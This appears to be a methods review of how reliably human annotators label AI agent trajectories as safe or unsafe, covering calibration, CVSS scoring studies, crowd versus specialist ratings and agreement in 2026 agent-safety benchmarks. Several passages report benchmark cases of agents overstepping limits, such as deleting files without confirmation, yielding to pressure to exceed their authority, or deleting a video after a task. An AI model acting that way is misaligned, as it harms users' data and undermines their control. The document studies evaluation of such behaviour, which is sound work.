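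More detailed instructions did not solve the problem. Giving GPT-4.1 mini the full policy hardly changed its verdicts. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed six of the 11 forbidden changes without the policy and none with it. But with the policy, it also failed 40 of the 55 episodes that the human annotators had judged correct on all three questions, up from 11 without it. A simple program caught all 11 forbidden changes by checking whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one had occurred, but this is less impressive because Im had used the same check to help define the 11 cases.

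### A round that avoids these faults

A team can test calibration properly with little more labelling than these projects did. It would draw two test sets and a practice set at random from one pool of trajectories. With four annotators, one pair would label the first test set before calibration and the second afterwards, and the other pair would label them in the opposite order. If one set were easier, it would raise agreement before calibration for one pair and after calibration for the other, so the difference in difficulty would cancel out in the average.

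All four annotators would discuss only the practice trajectories, so that they would not have settled any test case before labelling it. The team would decide beforehand how many meetings to hold and which coefficient to use, and would freeze the rubric before the second labelling. Another pair could label both sets without attending the meeting or seeing the revised rubric, to show how much agreement rises through practice alone. Labels from a newcomer who received only the revised rubric would show how much of the annotators' shared understanding it had captured.

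The team would calculate agreement from the independent labels, before any adjudication, and include every trajectory and every annotator. If it later excluded some, it could report a second figure for the rest. It would also report how many trajectories each annotator called unsafe and how many both did, since Im's overall agreement rose while agreement about violations fell. After the main comparison, annotators could relabel their first test set. Those labels would show which harms they had stopped flagging under the new rules, but would not count as evidence of better agreement.

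Measuring the effect of calibration also requires enough trajectories. Suppose two annotators label one set before calibration and a different set afterwards, and their true rate of raw agreement rises from 65% to 74%, the rise observed in Im's study. The team would need about 390 trajectories in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5% significance level. For a rise from 65% to 85%, about 70 per set would be enough. Five long trajectories per round are enough to find gaps in a rubric, but far too few to measure whether filling those gaps has improved agreement.

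## Comparisons of specialists with other annotators

Besides using rubrics and calibration to change what annotators know about a task, a team can change who the annotators are. Security professionals are an obvious choice for judging agents that run commands and handle private data. Many of them already score the severity of software flaws so that companies can decide which to fix first. This work is the closest studied parallel to grading the severity of an agent's actions.

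Specialists might label the tidying run differently from other people for three reasons. They may see evidence that others miss, such as a command that bypasses the recycle bin. They may know the rubric better, including that it counts an unconfirmed deletion as unsafe even if the user turns out not to mind. Or they may share a view of harm from their professional training, such as that every irreversible action is serious.

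Annotators who see more evidence should label more accurately. Knowing the rubric or sharing a professional view only brings their labels closer to that rubric or view, which may leave out harms that matter to users.

### How analysts score software flaws

The standard method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which works much like a checklist. In version 3, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions, called metrics. The first two are where the attacker has to be, such as at the machine or anywhere on the internet (Attack Vector), and whether the attack depends on conditions outside the attacker's control (Attack Complexity). The analyst then records what access the attacker needs beforehand (Privileges Required), whether somebody else has to do something, such as open a file (User Interaction), and whether the damage can spread beyond the component that contains the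 flaw (Scope). The other three metrics are how badly an attack would affect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system or its data.

A formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. Scores below 4 are low, 4 to 6.9 medium, 7 to 8.9 high, and 9 or above critical.

A single answer can change a flaw's CVSS severity grade. One flaw in Adobe Acrobat and another in Google Chrome both let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a doctored PDF. In the official CVSS examples, the two flaws have identical answers except on Attack Vector, which is "local" for Acrobat and "network" for Chrome, so Acrobat's flaw scores 7.8 and Chrome's 8.8. An analyst who also thought the damage in Chrome could spread to other components would score its flaw 9.6, raising the grade from high to critical.

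The parallel with agent safety is imperfect. Analysts score what an attacker could do with a flaw, while trajectory annotators grade what an agent did. In the studies below, the people scoring flaws also worked from descriptions only a few sentences long, so they ran no risk of overlooking a step in a long record.

### Students and professionals

Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018), in *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, compared 35 computer-science students with no security training, 19 students specialising in security, and 19 security professionals with a median of six years' experience. All participants attended the same introductory seminar and then had 90 minutes to score 30 flaws. The researchers compared these scores with those of the group that maintains CVSS, so they measured accuracy against a reference, not agreement between scorers. They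 left out the Scope metric.

The professionals made fewer errors than the untrained students on all seven remaining metrics. On Attack Complexity, which has only two possible answers, the untrained students were wrong 47% of the time, and the security students and professionals 35%. The professionals clearly beat the security students only on User Interaction, where the professionals were wrong 28% of the time and the security students 45%.

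The gap between trained and untrained people probably has little to do with knowledge of the rubric, since they all had the same seminar and nobody had scored flaws with version 3 before. Security training more likely helped the trained people understand what a description implied. This is encouraging for a team that can recruit security students but not working professionals.

However, Allodi and colleagues could not assign people to these groups at random. The two sets of students came from different universities, and the professionals had signed up for a CVSS course. With only 19 people in each trained group, the study could also have missed a moderate advantage for the professionals.

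The kind of expertise may matter more than the amount. Among the professionals, those who knew more about attack techniques had less than half the odds of an error on Attack Vector and Attack Complexity. Each additional year of experience was associated with 14% lower odds of an error on User Interaction and 20% lower odds on Privileges Required, but with no clear change on the other five metrics. These results come from the 13 professionals who completed a questionnaire, so one or two unusual people could account for them.

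The error rates also imply that trained people would often disagree. If two professionals each choose the wrong one of two answers 35% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 55% of cases (0.65² + 0.35²), only slightly more than the 50% expected from random guessing. They would probably agree more often than that, because some descriptions were much harder to score than others, so both would tend to make mistakes on the same flaws.

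If specialists do better because they get more information from a description, giving other people the missing information should help. Allodi, Banescu and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying Relevant Information Cues for Vulnerability Assessment Using CVSS*, tested this with 67 software-engineering students who scored 16 vulnerabilities. The students received extra notes from the group that maintains CVSS, and the notes each student saw were assigned at random.

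Notes that described the attack reduced errors on Attack Complexity and Confidentiality, and notes that named the type of flaw reduced errors on User Interaction. In one case, the public description mentioned an attacker who intercepts web traffic. The added note explained that the attacker must be able to alter traffic between the victim and a website the victim has visited, and students who read it made fewer mistakes about what the attack required.

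Other notes mentioned known threats, such as an existing tool for exploiting the flaw, and these led students to make more errors on four of the seven metrics. The information was true but irrelevant, because the CVSS base score covers only the technical properties of a flaw. Annotators of the tidying run would similarly benefit from a note that the command bypasses the recycle bin, but a note that the same agent had once wiped a company's server might lead them to grade this run too harshly.

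The experiment measured accuracy rather than agreement, but the students sometimes agreed on a wrong answer. For a flaw in virtual-machine software, 89% wrongly chose "local" as the Attack Vector, so two students picked at random would both have chosen it about four times in five.

### Experienced scorers disagree with each other and with themselves

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) measured agreement directly in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, a survey of 196 people who were scoring flaws with CVSS at the time and had done so for 6.5 years on average. Each participant scored four flaws from one of two sets, chosen at random.

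Many of the disagreements were about how to apply a rule to a familiar situation. In one type of attack, malicious code planted on a web page runs when somebody visits. Whether the visit counts as User Interaction is debatable. It does in the official examples, and 58% of participants agreed. When the victim had to click on a specially made link, 76% said interaction was required. For the two PDF flaws, about 30% of participants chose a different Attack Vector from the official one for Chrome, and about 40% did for Acrobat.

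Results for the Scope metric were worse. For each of the five flaws on which Wunder and colleagues analysed it, about 60% of participants answered "unchanged" and 40% "changed", although the official answer was "changed" for two flaws and "unchanged" for three. The answers therefore hardly depended on the flaw. Two participants chosen at random would have agreed about 52% of the time.

These figures overstate how much analysts disagree in general, because the researchers built the survey around metrics and flaws that experienced analysts had told them caused arguments. But the flaws were familiar ones, including the types at the top of a widely used list of dangerous software weaknesses, and most participants reported scoring similar ones often. An earlier survey that Wunder and colleagues cite used randomly selected flaws and an older version of CVSS, and 38% of its severity ratings differed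 from those in the US national database.

The choice of coefficient also affects how large the disagreement appears. Wunder and colleagues used Finn's coefficient, which compares the spread of answers with the spread expected if people chose at random. It was 0.21 for Acrobat's Attack Vector but 0.75 for a flaw in a banking app, although about 60% of participants gave the most common answer in each case. For the app, most of the others chose "adjacent network", the neighbouring option on the scale, which counts as a small disagreement. For Acrobat, the two most popular answers were two steps apart, which lowers the coefficient more.

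Splitting severity into separate questions did not stop people from deciding on the grade first. One participant chose "physical" as the Attack Vector for a minor weakness just to force a low score. Others thought that this weakness was not a vulnerability and should score 0. A safety team that calculates severity from a checklist could have the same problem, because annotators who see the resulting grade can change their answers until the grade feels right. Hiding the grade until they have finished would remove that temptation.

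Wunder and colleagues found that years of experience with CVSS did not predict correct scoring, which they judged by the official examples. The best predictor was how many of seven questions about the manual's rules a participant answered correctly. People who consulted the documents while scoring also did better, but those who rated their own knowledge of the documents highly did not. Many experienced users had misunderstood basic rules. Availability in CVSS refers to whether a service keeps working, not whether its data can be reached, but 112 of the 196 participants thought it covered both. About 30% had never consulted the manual.

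This result is partly circular, since the manual supplied both the quiz answers and the correct scores. It is still the clearest evidence that experience and knowledge of the rubric are separate. The statistical model explained only about 12% of the variation in performance, so nobody could pick out reliable scorers with much confidence from a quiz or a CV.

The conflict with the earlier finding that experience helped on two metrics is limited to User Interaction, because the three metrics that Wunder and colleagues examined did not include the other one, Privileges Required. On User Interaction, the survey of 196 people deserves more weight than the questionnaire answers of 13.

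Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, mixed with two new ones. The severity grade differed for 68% of these participants, which apparently means that they changed at least one of their two grades. Of the 118 repeated grades, 51 (43%) changed. Wunder and colleagues had picked some of these flaws because participants disagreed about them, so grades for ordinary flaws are probably more stable. Even so, some of the disagreement between evaluators must arise because the same person can grade the same flaw differently at different times.

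Version 4 of CVSS, released in November 2023, removed Scope. Analysts now rate harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems separately. The new version also divides required user interaction into passive and active, which may help with cases such as visiting an infected page. These changes address two of the disputed rules, but Wunder and colleagues tested version 3.1, so their results cannot show whether analysts agree more under version 4.

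### Safety specialists and the crowd

Unlike security analysts, content-safety specialists often write the rules that others apply. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected labels for 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. After they removed 19 careless raters, each conversation had labels from 104 people in the United States, recruited to balance age and ethnic groups. Each conversation also had a reference label from Google's trust-and-safety specialists, who design rating guidelines and oversee safety evaluations.

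| | Specialists: safe | Specialists: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd majority: safe | 46% | 30% |
| Crowd majority: unsafe | 4% | 20% |

The specialists and the crowd majority disagreed about 34% of the conversations, and in nearly all of these cases only the specialists considered the conversation unsafe. The crowd majority flagged two-fifths of the conversations that the specialists flagged. Kappa between the two sets of labels, calculated from the table, is 0.32. The crowd's lower rate is surprising because each crowd annotator answered 16 safety questions, and a single "yes" counted as an "unsafe" label.

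None of these figures measures how well specialists agree with each other. One specialist wrote each reference label, and a pool of five then verified it. People are more likely to accept an existing label than to arrive at it independently, so even unanimous approval would have been weak evidence that the specialists would have agreed if they had labeled separately. The sample also contained equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations by design, so the 34% would probably differ for ordinary chatbot use.

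Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, looked at why the labels differed. The conversations were in plain English and had at most five turns, so missed evidence probably explains little of the gap. The remaining explanations are knowledge of the rules and different views of harm, and there are signs of both.

Knowledge of company policy seems to explain some of the disagreements between the specialists and the crowd. In one conversation, a user talked cheerfully about setting off fireworks on the Fourth of July and the chatbot joined in. The specialists labelled it unsafe because fireworks are regulated goods. An ordinary American would have little reason to think of that, especially since the law on fireworks varies by state. The crowd and the specialists cited policy violations about equally often, but for different conversations. Agreement between individual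 crowd members and the specialists, on a scale similar to kappa, was only 0.13 for policy violations, compared with 0.31 for harmful content and 0.40 for political affiliation.

In other cases, the specialists and the crowd seem to have disagreed about what counts as harmful. The specialists cited bias about inherited attributes, such as race, for 24.6% of conversations and the crowd for 11.6%. For bias about gender or sexuality, the figures were 11.5% and 2.8%. When a user asked why Asian people were "so scrawny" and the chatbot replied by asking why the user wanted to know, the specialists labelled the conversation unsafe, but 70 of the 104 crowd members called it safe. The crowd's answers on sexist conversations were fairly consistent, which suggests that many crowd members shared a view that differed from the specialists' rather than simply being confused.

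Wang and colleagues argue that researchers should treat such differences as reflecting two kinds of expertise, not mistakes by the crowd. Specialists know the institution's policies, while crowd members know from experience what people like them find harmful. This is a fair objection to scoring crowd members only by how often they match the specialists, but it does not settle which label to use. If the purpose is to enforce a company's policy, the specialists' label on the fireworks conversation may be right even if nobody else would have given it.

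The comparison also cannot show how much of the gap comes from policy knowledge, because no crowd annotators received the specialists' full policy. Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement among lay annotators in Röttger's experiment, so the full policy might have narrowed this gap too. Disagreement that remained after the crowd had read and understood the policy would be better evidence that the two groups view harm differently.

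The crowd annotators also disagreed with one another. In another conversation, a user proposed looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied enthusiastically. The specialists labelled this unsafe, as did 71% of Black annotators and 70% of Latino annotators, but only 44% of white annotators. A team that recruited only white annotators might have recorded a majority for "safe".

### When specialists flag less

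The specialists in DICES were stricter than the crowd, but this is not always the case. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,000 images that AI models produced from harmless-looking prompts. Five raters trained in safety policy and about 32 lay raters judged each image. The lay raters came from a pool of 630 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities. For 25% of the images, most of the trained raters said "safe" while the lay raters considered the image unsafe.

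The disagreement was greatest for bias. Lay raters objected to stereotypes that the trained raters had passed, such as secretaries shown as women in provocative clothes. For some violent images the pattern reversed, and trained raters flagged pictures that lay raters did not mind. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the policy may have gaps on bias. In DICES, however, specialists cited bias more often than the crowd did, so professional training does not seem to make people uniformly more or less sensitive to it. Their sensitivity probably depends on which policy they learned and what kind of material they are judging.

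Rastogi and colleagues chose images on which the trained raters had disagreed with each other or with the person who submitted the image, so the 25% is not an estimate for ordinary images. At most two of the five trained raters had called the image unsafe in 76% of cases in the study, compared with 47% in the full collection. The selection therefore gave lay raters many more opportunities to object to an image that specialists had passed.

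The response scales differed too. Trained raters could answer only "safe", "unsafe" or "unsure". Lay raters scored each image from 0 to 4 on how harmful it was to them and how harmful it might be to others, and the analysis used the higher score. A lay rater could therefore record that an image was slightly offensive, while a trained rater with the same view might have had to call it safe.

The published vote counts also allow an estimate of how well the trained raters agreed with one another. If "unsure" counts as not unsafe, their Fleiss' kappa was about 0.79 across the full collection of more than 5,000 images but only about 0.29 on the 1,000 in the study. The raters used the same policy and had the same kind of training in both cases, so most of the difference comes from which images the researchers kept. The lay raters' reliability on those 1,000 images averaged 0.25, close to the trained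 raters' 0.29, but the comparison is unfair to the trained raters because the researchers selected images partly for the trained raters' disagreements. A fair test would have both groups label a random sample on the same scale.

### Community members as experts

Expertise can also come from local knowledge rather than professional training. *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues) compared two kinds of annotator on 1,851 tweets with images, posted by young people connected to gangs in Chicago. Two were African American Chicagoans whom a local violence-prevention organisation had chosen because they knew the area, its language and its gangs. The other two were graduate students in social work. The annotators marked whether each tweet expressed aggression, loss or substance use.

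The students received far more instruction than the community experts. They learned about the local gangs and their rivalries, spent a week observing Twitter accounts, and labelled 100 practice tweets with feedback. The experts learned how to use the software, but the researchers gave them no definitions because they wanted the experts' own understanding of the categories.

| Labels for aggression | Students | Community experts |
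|---|---|---|
| Tweets each annotator flagged | 2.9% and 4.8% | 13.4% and 20.3% |
| Flagged by at least one of the pair | 6.7% | 23.6% |
| Flagged by both | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| Raw agreement | 94.3% | 86.6% |
| Correlation between their labels | 0.23 | 0.54 |

The students' raw agreement is higher mainly because they both flagged few tweets. The students agreed on about 15% of the tweets that at least one of them flagged, while the community experts agreed on 43% of theirs.

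Interviews with the community experts showed some of what the students had missed. The experts could tell from a hand gesture whether someone was showing loyalty to a gang or insulting it. They recognised that a handmade card had been sent from prison and that a drawing showed local rappers who had been killed. Hand gestures were strongly associated with disagreement between the students and the experts, but not with disagreement between the two students, because neither student treated gestures as a sign of aggression. Researchers could not have found the problem from the students' labels alone, and Patton and colleagues point out that adding more annotators from outside the community would probably not have helped.

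Missed evidence may not explain the whole difference. Patton and colleagues suggest that the community experts might flag aggression readily because overlooking a real threat could get someone they know killed. The students may have flagged less to avoid stereotyping young Black people. Both groups could therefore have understood a tweet the same way and still labelled it differently. The study had no outside evidence of which tweets led to violence or were meant as threats, so it measures agreement within and between the two pairs, not accuracy. Given what the experts could explain about the extra tweets they flagged, many were probably aggressive, but some may have been false alarms.

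The experts were not more consistent than the students on every label. For loss, the students' labels correlated at 0.82 and the experts' at 0.66. For substance use, the two pairs were about equal. In nearly all disagreements between the two groups about substance use where the picture contained a joint, the students had applied the label and the experts had not. The experts worked quickly and admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident, so part of their disagreement came from mistakes.

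With only two people in each group, individual habits could account for some of these differences. The groups differed in training and instructions as well as background. But misreading such posts can have severe consequences. Patton and colleagues cite a case in New York in which misinterpreted gestures on Facebook contributed to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had no connection with the crime.

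Agent safety has equivalents of community experts. A nurse might notice that an agent has moved an appointment that a patient could not safely delay, and a payroll clerk might notice that a payment went out a day too late. A security professional could check every command in those trajectories and miss both harms. For the tidying run, the relevant expert may be the student who lost their thesis drafts.

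### Working out which kind of help is needed

A team that finds out what specialists contribute may not need to hire them for every label. It could ask a systems administrator to add neutral notes to a sample of trajectories, explaining what each command did but not whether it was acceptable. Two groups of lay annotators would label the sample, one with the notes and one without, while specialists labelled it independently. If the notes brought the lay labels much closer to the specialists', the specialists' main advantage was understanding what the commands did, and a few of them could write notes for many other annotators.

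The notes would have to leave out facts that the rubric excludes, since irrelevant details increased errors in the experiment with 67 students. Whoever writes the notes also influences what the lay annotators notice, so they may all overlook a harm missing from the notes.

A short quiz on the rubric would help to identify annotators who need training, whether they are specialists or lay annotators who already have the notes. The CVSS survey gives little reason to exempt senior annotators.

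Annotators who have the same evidence and understand the same rules may still disagree. The team should then ask people affected by the agent's action, record where their answers differ from the specialists', and decide openly which view the rubric should adopt.

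## Agreement reported for agent trajectories

Seven agent-safety benchmarks from 2026 report how closely their human annotators agreed. In the studies of customer-service agents and agent teams, annotators labelled before and after discussion. The benchmarks measured agreement only once for each label, under a single rubric. Comparing them can suggest whether rubric detail, annotator expertise or calibration training is worth testing on agent trajectories, but it can't show how much any of these helped.

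In two of the benchmarks, *LPS-Bench* and *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged whole runs as safe or unsafe. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* simulates users who press an agent to overstep its authority, usually over several turns.

Other studies had annotators judge single steps. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) had them decide whether each step by a computer-use agent served the user's request. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed phone-use agents a risky screen, such as a payment page, and had annotators label the next action safe, unsafe or neither. "Neither" covers cases where the agent avoids harm only because it does nothing relevant. *AURA-EVAL* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) cut trajectories off at a risky moment and had a model write the next thought and action. Annotators labelled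 whether the action was safe, its type, and how far the thought recognised the risk.

The table adds the agreement figures from Yang and colleagues and *ATBench*. Where three people labelled each case, raw agreement is the average over pairs of annotators.

| Source | Label | Rubric | Annotators | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LPS-Bench* | Safe, unsafe or failed to run | A criterion for each case | Two project members with agent-safety backgrounds | 216 trajectories | 97.2% raw |
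| Jia and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | Guidelines with examples, plus a short safety boundary for each case | Students with AI backgrounds, two per trajectory | 160 trajectories | 80.0% raw |
| Shang and colleagues | Safe or unsafe | Definitions on screen throughout | Three per item, from a pool of six | 84 actions | 88.9% raw, alpha 0.76 |
| Shang and colleagues | Six types of action | As above | As above | 77 actions | 78.4% raw, alpha 0.73 |
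| Shang and colleagues | Four levels of risk recognition | As above | As above | 82 thoughts | 63.8% raw, alpha 0.51 |
| Tang and colleagues | Safe, unsafe or neither | A protocol for what needs the user's permission | Two product-operations professionals | 158 representative actions | 86.1% raw, kappa 0.78 |
| Tang and colleagues | As above | As above | As above | 40 borderline actions | 85.0% raw, kappa 0.75 |
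| Ning and colleagues | Aligned, or one of three kinds of misaligned | Detailed guideline with a checklist | Three annotators | 2,264 steps | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |
| Yang and colleagues | Risk of tool calls, 0 to 3 | Manual and calibration examples | Trained annotators on a professional platform | 128 groups of four trajectories | 91.5% raw |
| Yang and colleagues | Helpfulness, 0 to 3 | As above | As above | As above | 49.6% raw |
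| *ATBench* | Source of the risk (8 types) | Full definitions and a rule for choosing one main label | Three computer-science graduate students | 50 unsafe trajectories | 85% match with reference label |
| *ATBench* | How the agent failed (14 types) | As above | As above | As above | 67% match with reference label |

### Criteria written for each case

*LPS-Bench* has the highest raw agreement in the table, and its annotators had a written criterion for every case. In one case, a user asks the agent to log in with the office credentials and book seats at a show for "the product leads". To pass, the agent must notice before booking that the user hasn't said who the product leads are and that there are several office accounts. The annotator mainly has to check whether the agent raised these problems before booking.

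A criterion like this addresses two causes of disagreement, because it identifies the relevant evidence for annotators and defines what counts as unsafe in that case. For the tidying run, it might require the agent to ask before deleting any document it has not compared with the others.

Guidance for each case does not guarantee high agreement, though. Jia and colleagues gave annotators a short statement of what the agent was allowed to do in each case, but the paired annotators still disagreed on 32 of 160 trajectories. In one of their published scenarios, a user asks for a list of old files that might be deleted, and the agent may not delete any without explicit confirmation. The user then tells the agent to remove the largest batch directly, without confirming each item, and it does. The automated judge labeled this unsafe, but a person could reasonably think that the user had just given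 confirmation. This suggests that annotators can know what the agent is allowed to do and still disagree about whether it stayed within those limits.

The gap between 97.2% and 80.0% is too large to be sampling error, and label balance does not explain it either. With two labels, the agreement expected by chance from pooled labels is at least 50%, so 80.0% agreement gives Jia's annotators a kappa of at most 0.60. The automated evaluator's results for the three agents in the *LPS-Bench* sample suggest that about a third of those trajectories were safe, which would make kappa for that sample about 0.94.

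The *LPS-Bench* trajectories may have been clearer. The evaluator rated the strongest of the three agents safe about 79% of the time and the weakest about 6%, averaged over the nine types of risk. Many of the weakest agent's runs were probably unsafe in obvious ways. The two annotators also belonged to the project, so they may have shared an understanding of the criteria that outsiders would lack.

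Even if case-specific criteria raise agreement, they suit benchmarks better than real use. *LPS-Bench* builds each case around a particular risk, so what could go wrong is known from the start. A company reviewing thousands of ordinary agent runs would not know in advance which ones needed a criterion about duplicate files. It could still write criteria for common operations, such as deletions and payments, and show annotators the ones that apply to each run.

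### Label detail as a rival explanation

A project may report high agreement because its labelling question was easy. The best evidence comes from comparisons within a study, where the rubric's style and the annotators stay the same. In *ATBench*, the same three people labelled the same 50 trajectories and matched the reference label much more often for the source of the risk than for how the agent failed.

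A full audit of the benchmark's 1,000 trajectories gave a similar result. Five reviewers made only 5 corrections to safety labels but 165 to the detailed labels. The detailed-label corrections affected 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the reviewers were correcting existing labels, which people tend to accept. The team had also generated each trajectory to be either safe or unsafe, so probably few of the safety labels were wrong to begin with.

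Automated evaluators were also least accurate on the failure label. GPT-5.4 identified the correct source of risk for 33.6% of unsafe trajectories, the correct harm for 30.2% and the correct failure for only 13.5%. The failure label is difficult partly because annotators must choose one main failure even when the agent made two mistakes, as in the tidying run.

The number of labels seems to matter less than what annotators are asked to judge. In Shang's study, raw agreement was about ten percentage points lower when annotators chose among six types of action than when they chose between safe and unsafe, but alpha was only 0.03 lower. The published figures imply that chance agreement was about 54% with two labels and 20% with six, so correcting for chance removes most of the difference in raw agreement.

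Alpha was much lower for risk recognition, although that label has only four levels. Annotators had to decide whether a model's written thought ignored a risk, mentioned it as a fact, treated it as a concern or predicted a consequence. The boundaries between these levels are gradual, whereas an annotator can usually see from the text whether an agent refused or asked for confirmation. Shang and colleagues also counted disagreements between neighbouring levels as full disagreements, which may have lowered alpha.

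Label detail does not predict which benchmark has higher agreement. Ning's annotators chose among four labels and reached a kappa of 0.84, while Jia's chose between two and reached at most 0.60. This is a good reason to compare rubrics only when they ask annotators the same question.

### Which cases remain in the calculation

Shang and colleagues sampled 251 items for human labelling and later dropped eight, seven from the action-type task and one from the risk-recognition task. Four had scenarios too ambiguous to tell what the user had asked for, and the other four had more than one defensible label.

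None of the eight concerned whether an action was safe, so the alpha of 0.76 for safety labels is unaffected. The figure for action types may be somewhat inflated. In the worst case, where all three annotators chose different labels for each of the seven dropped actions, including those actions would reduce raw agreement from 78% to 72% and alpha from 0.73 to about 0.65.

The team also removed the four ambiguous scenarios from the benchmark, along with others that had the same problem. Removing items with no defensible label makes sense when the aim is to score models against a reference, but users do give agents unclear instructions, and these can lead to harm. In *LPS-Bench*, agents did worst when a request left out details they should have asked about, acting safely in only about 7% of those cases on average. Those requests were clear enough for a team to write a pass criterion, so their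 ambiguity is not quite the same. Even so, a team that drops unclear requests should keep a list of them and report how many there were.

Shang's sampling, by contrast, probably made agreement among human annotators lower than it would have been on a random sample. The team deliberately included items on which five model judges had disagreed, and these made up 46 of the 84 safety items.

In Tang's study, agreement on borderline actions was almost as high as on representative ones. With only 40 borderline actions, the 95% confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.57 to 0.91, so a substantial difference is possible. The actions may also have been borderline for the automatic scoring rules rather than for people.

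Ning and colleagues filtered cases before measuring agreement. An experienced annotator removed uninformative steps, such as waiting or clicking on an empty part of the screen, and three others labelled the rest. This filtering could have raised or lowered kappa. Given the final mix of labels, a kappa of 0.84 implies raw agreement of about 90%. If the annotator had removed 1,000 steps that the other three would all have labelled aligned, as the guideline directs, keeping those steps would have raised kappa to about 0.86. If each of the three had instead independently labelled a fifth of those steps irrelevant to the task, kappa would have fallen to about 0.70.

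The team's method of collecting trajectories probably also made labelling easier. It kept attacked runs only if the attack had succeeded, and created many of the harmful accidents by inserting an unwanted action into a normal run. In one example, the user asks for a video's subtitles, and the agent extracts them and then deletes the video. Most people would recognise that as a mistake. They would be more likely to disagree about an agent that deletes what appear to be old duplicates during a tidying task.

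### High agreement when almost everything passes

In two of the benchmarks, one answer dominates, so raw agreement reveals little. Jia and colleagues also had two annotators check the quality of 160 generated scenarios. Their pass-or-fail decisions matched for 147 scenarios (91.9%), a higher rate than the 80.0% for safety labels. But the annotators gave only 13 "fail" decisions between them and disagreed on 13 scenarios, so they never failed the same scenario. Kappa is therefore zero or slightly negative, and the check provides no evidence that the two could consistently recognise a bad scenario.

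The 91.5% agreement on tool-call risk in Yang's study could have a similar problem. Most runs probably received high grades, since the automated judge passed more than 90% of the runs it scored for 14 of the 17 systems tested. At 91.5% agreement, kappa would be about 0.75 if human annotators gave the top grade to 80% of runs and split the rest evenly among the other grades, but only about 0.12 if they gave the top grade to 95%.

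Exact agreement on helpfulness was 49.6%, so kappa was at most 0.33. The same annotators, with the same training, may therefore have agreed much better on risk than on helpfulness, or hardly better at all. Publishing how often they gave each grade would show which is true.

### Expertise and training across the benchmarks

The differences in agreement in the table may not be due to expertise. Students with a general background in AI agreed on 80% of trajectories, while project members who knew agent safety agreed on 97%. However, the project members also had more specific criteria and possibly clearer cases, and the students in the *ATBench* study had a background in agent safety too. Tang's product-operations professionals did well with three labels. They knew how people use mobile apps, which may be more useful for judging a payment screen than knowledge of language models.

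The table's evidence on calibration is no clearer. Shang's annotators agreed on how to read the rubric before they began, and Yang's annotators completed calibration examples, but *LPS-Bench* reports the highest raw agreement without describing any calibration round. Two other steps may also have raised agreement in Yang's study: a quality reviewer checked every label, and annotators could flag unclear examples for exclusion or review.

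The benchmarks differ in their cases, label balance, questions, filtering and annotators, and with only seven of them, no statistical adjustment could separate the effects of these differences. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind would not help much, because teams that can afford specialists may also write better rubrics and choose cases more carefully.

Case-specific criteria are the most promising pattern to test. A team could randomly assign annotators to label one random set of trajectories with either a general rubric or the same rubric plus a criterion for each case. If it recruited both security professionals and other annotators for each version, it could also test whether the criteria reduce the need for expertise. The team would need about 200 trajectories per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in raw agreement from 80% to 90% if each condition used different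 trajectories, and usually fewer if both used the same ones.

Keeping the rubric on screen is easier to test. Shang's annotators could see the full definitions throughout, while many people who score software flaws rarely consult the manual. A team could randomly assign annotators to see the rubric beside every trajectory or to read it once at the start. The effect might grow over a long project as people forget the rules, so the team should compare agreement on the last cases as well as the first.

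### Severity grades and security professionals

Of the seven benchmarks, only Yang's reports agreement between human annotators on something like a severity grade, and that scale combines how likely harm is with how bad it would be. A grade of 1 means either that mild harm is likely or that severe harm is possible. One annotator might give the tidying run a 1 because they think the user certainly lost two minor drafts, and another because they think the user could have lost the only good copy of the thesis. These grades would count as exact agreement. Asking about likelihood and severity separately would reveal the difference.

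Tang and colleagues classified the consequences in their 700 cases as reversible but costly, socially irreversible, financially irreversible or destructive. They measured agreement only on whether actions were safe, unsafe or neither, so their study does not show whether two people would put a case in the same class. Ning and colleagues did not ask for a severity grade, but they report that disagreements about alignment came mainly from different views of how severe the harm was. Severity is therefore a likely source of disagreement even when annotators assign only a safety label.

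None of the agreement figures in the table come from annotators described in the benchmarks as security professionals. The case for hiring security professionals to label trajectories therefore still depends on the studies of software flaws.

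## Evidence on whether agreement narrows what counts as harm

Agreement figures from agent benchmarks cannot show whether annotators applied too narrow a definition of harm, because a narrow rubric can raise agreement while making annotators miss more harm, as in the worked model. To find out whether real rubrics do this, researchers need to measure both agreement and how well the ratings match something outside the rubric. Medical schools have measured both for decades because they have argued over whether to score candidates with checklists or by an expert's overall judgment.

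### Checklists and overall ratings in clinical examinations

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates complete tasks at a series of stations, such as interviewing an actor who plays a patient. An examiner ticks off actions on a checklist, rates the whole performance on a scale, or does both. Critics fear that checklists narrow what counts as good performance. Candidates earn marks for each listed question they ask, so a doctor who reaches the right diagnosis with three good questions may score below a student who asks all twenty.

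The best-known evidence for this is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999), in which overall ratings rose with expertise but checklist scores did not. Wood and Pugh point out that the study used only two stations, both in psychiatry. They repeated the comparison at 27 stations with internal medicine residents in their first four years of training. Overall ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. Checklists may be unusually poorly suited to psychiatric interviews, and the 1999 result is weak grounds for expecting them to miss expertise in general.

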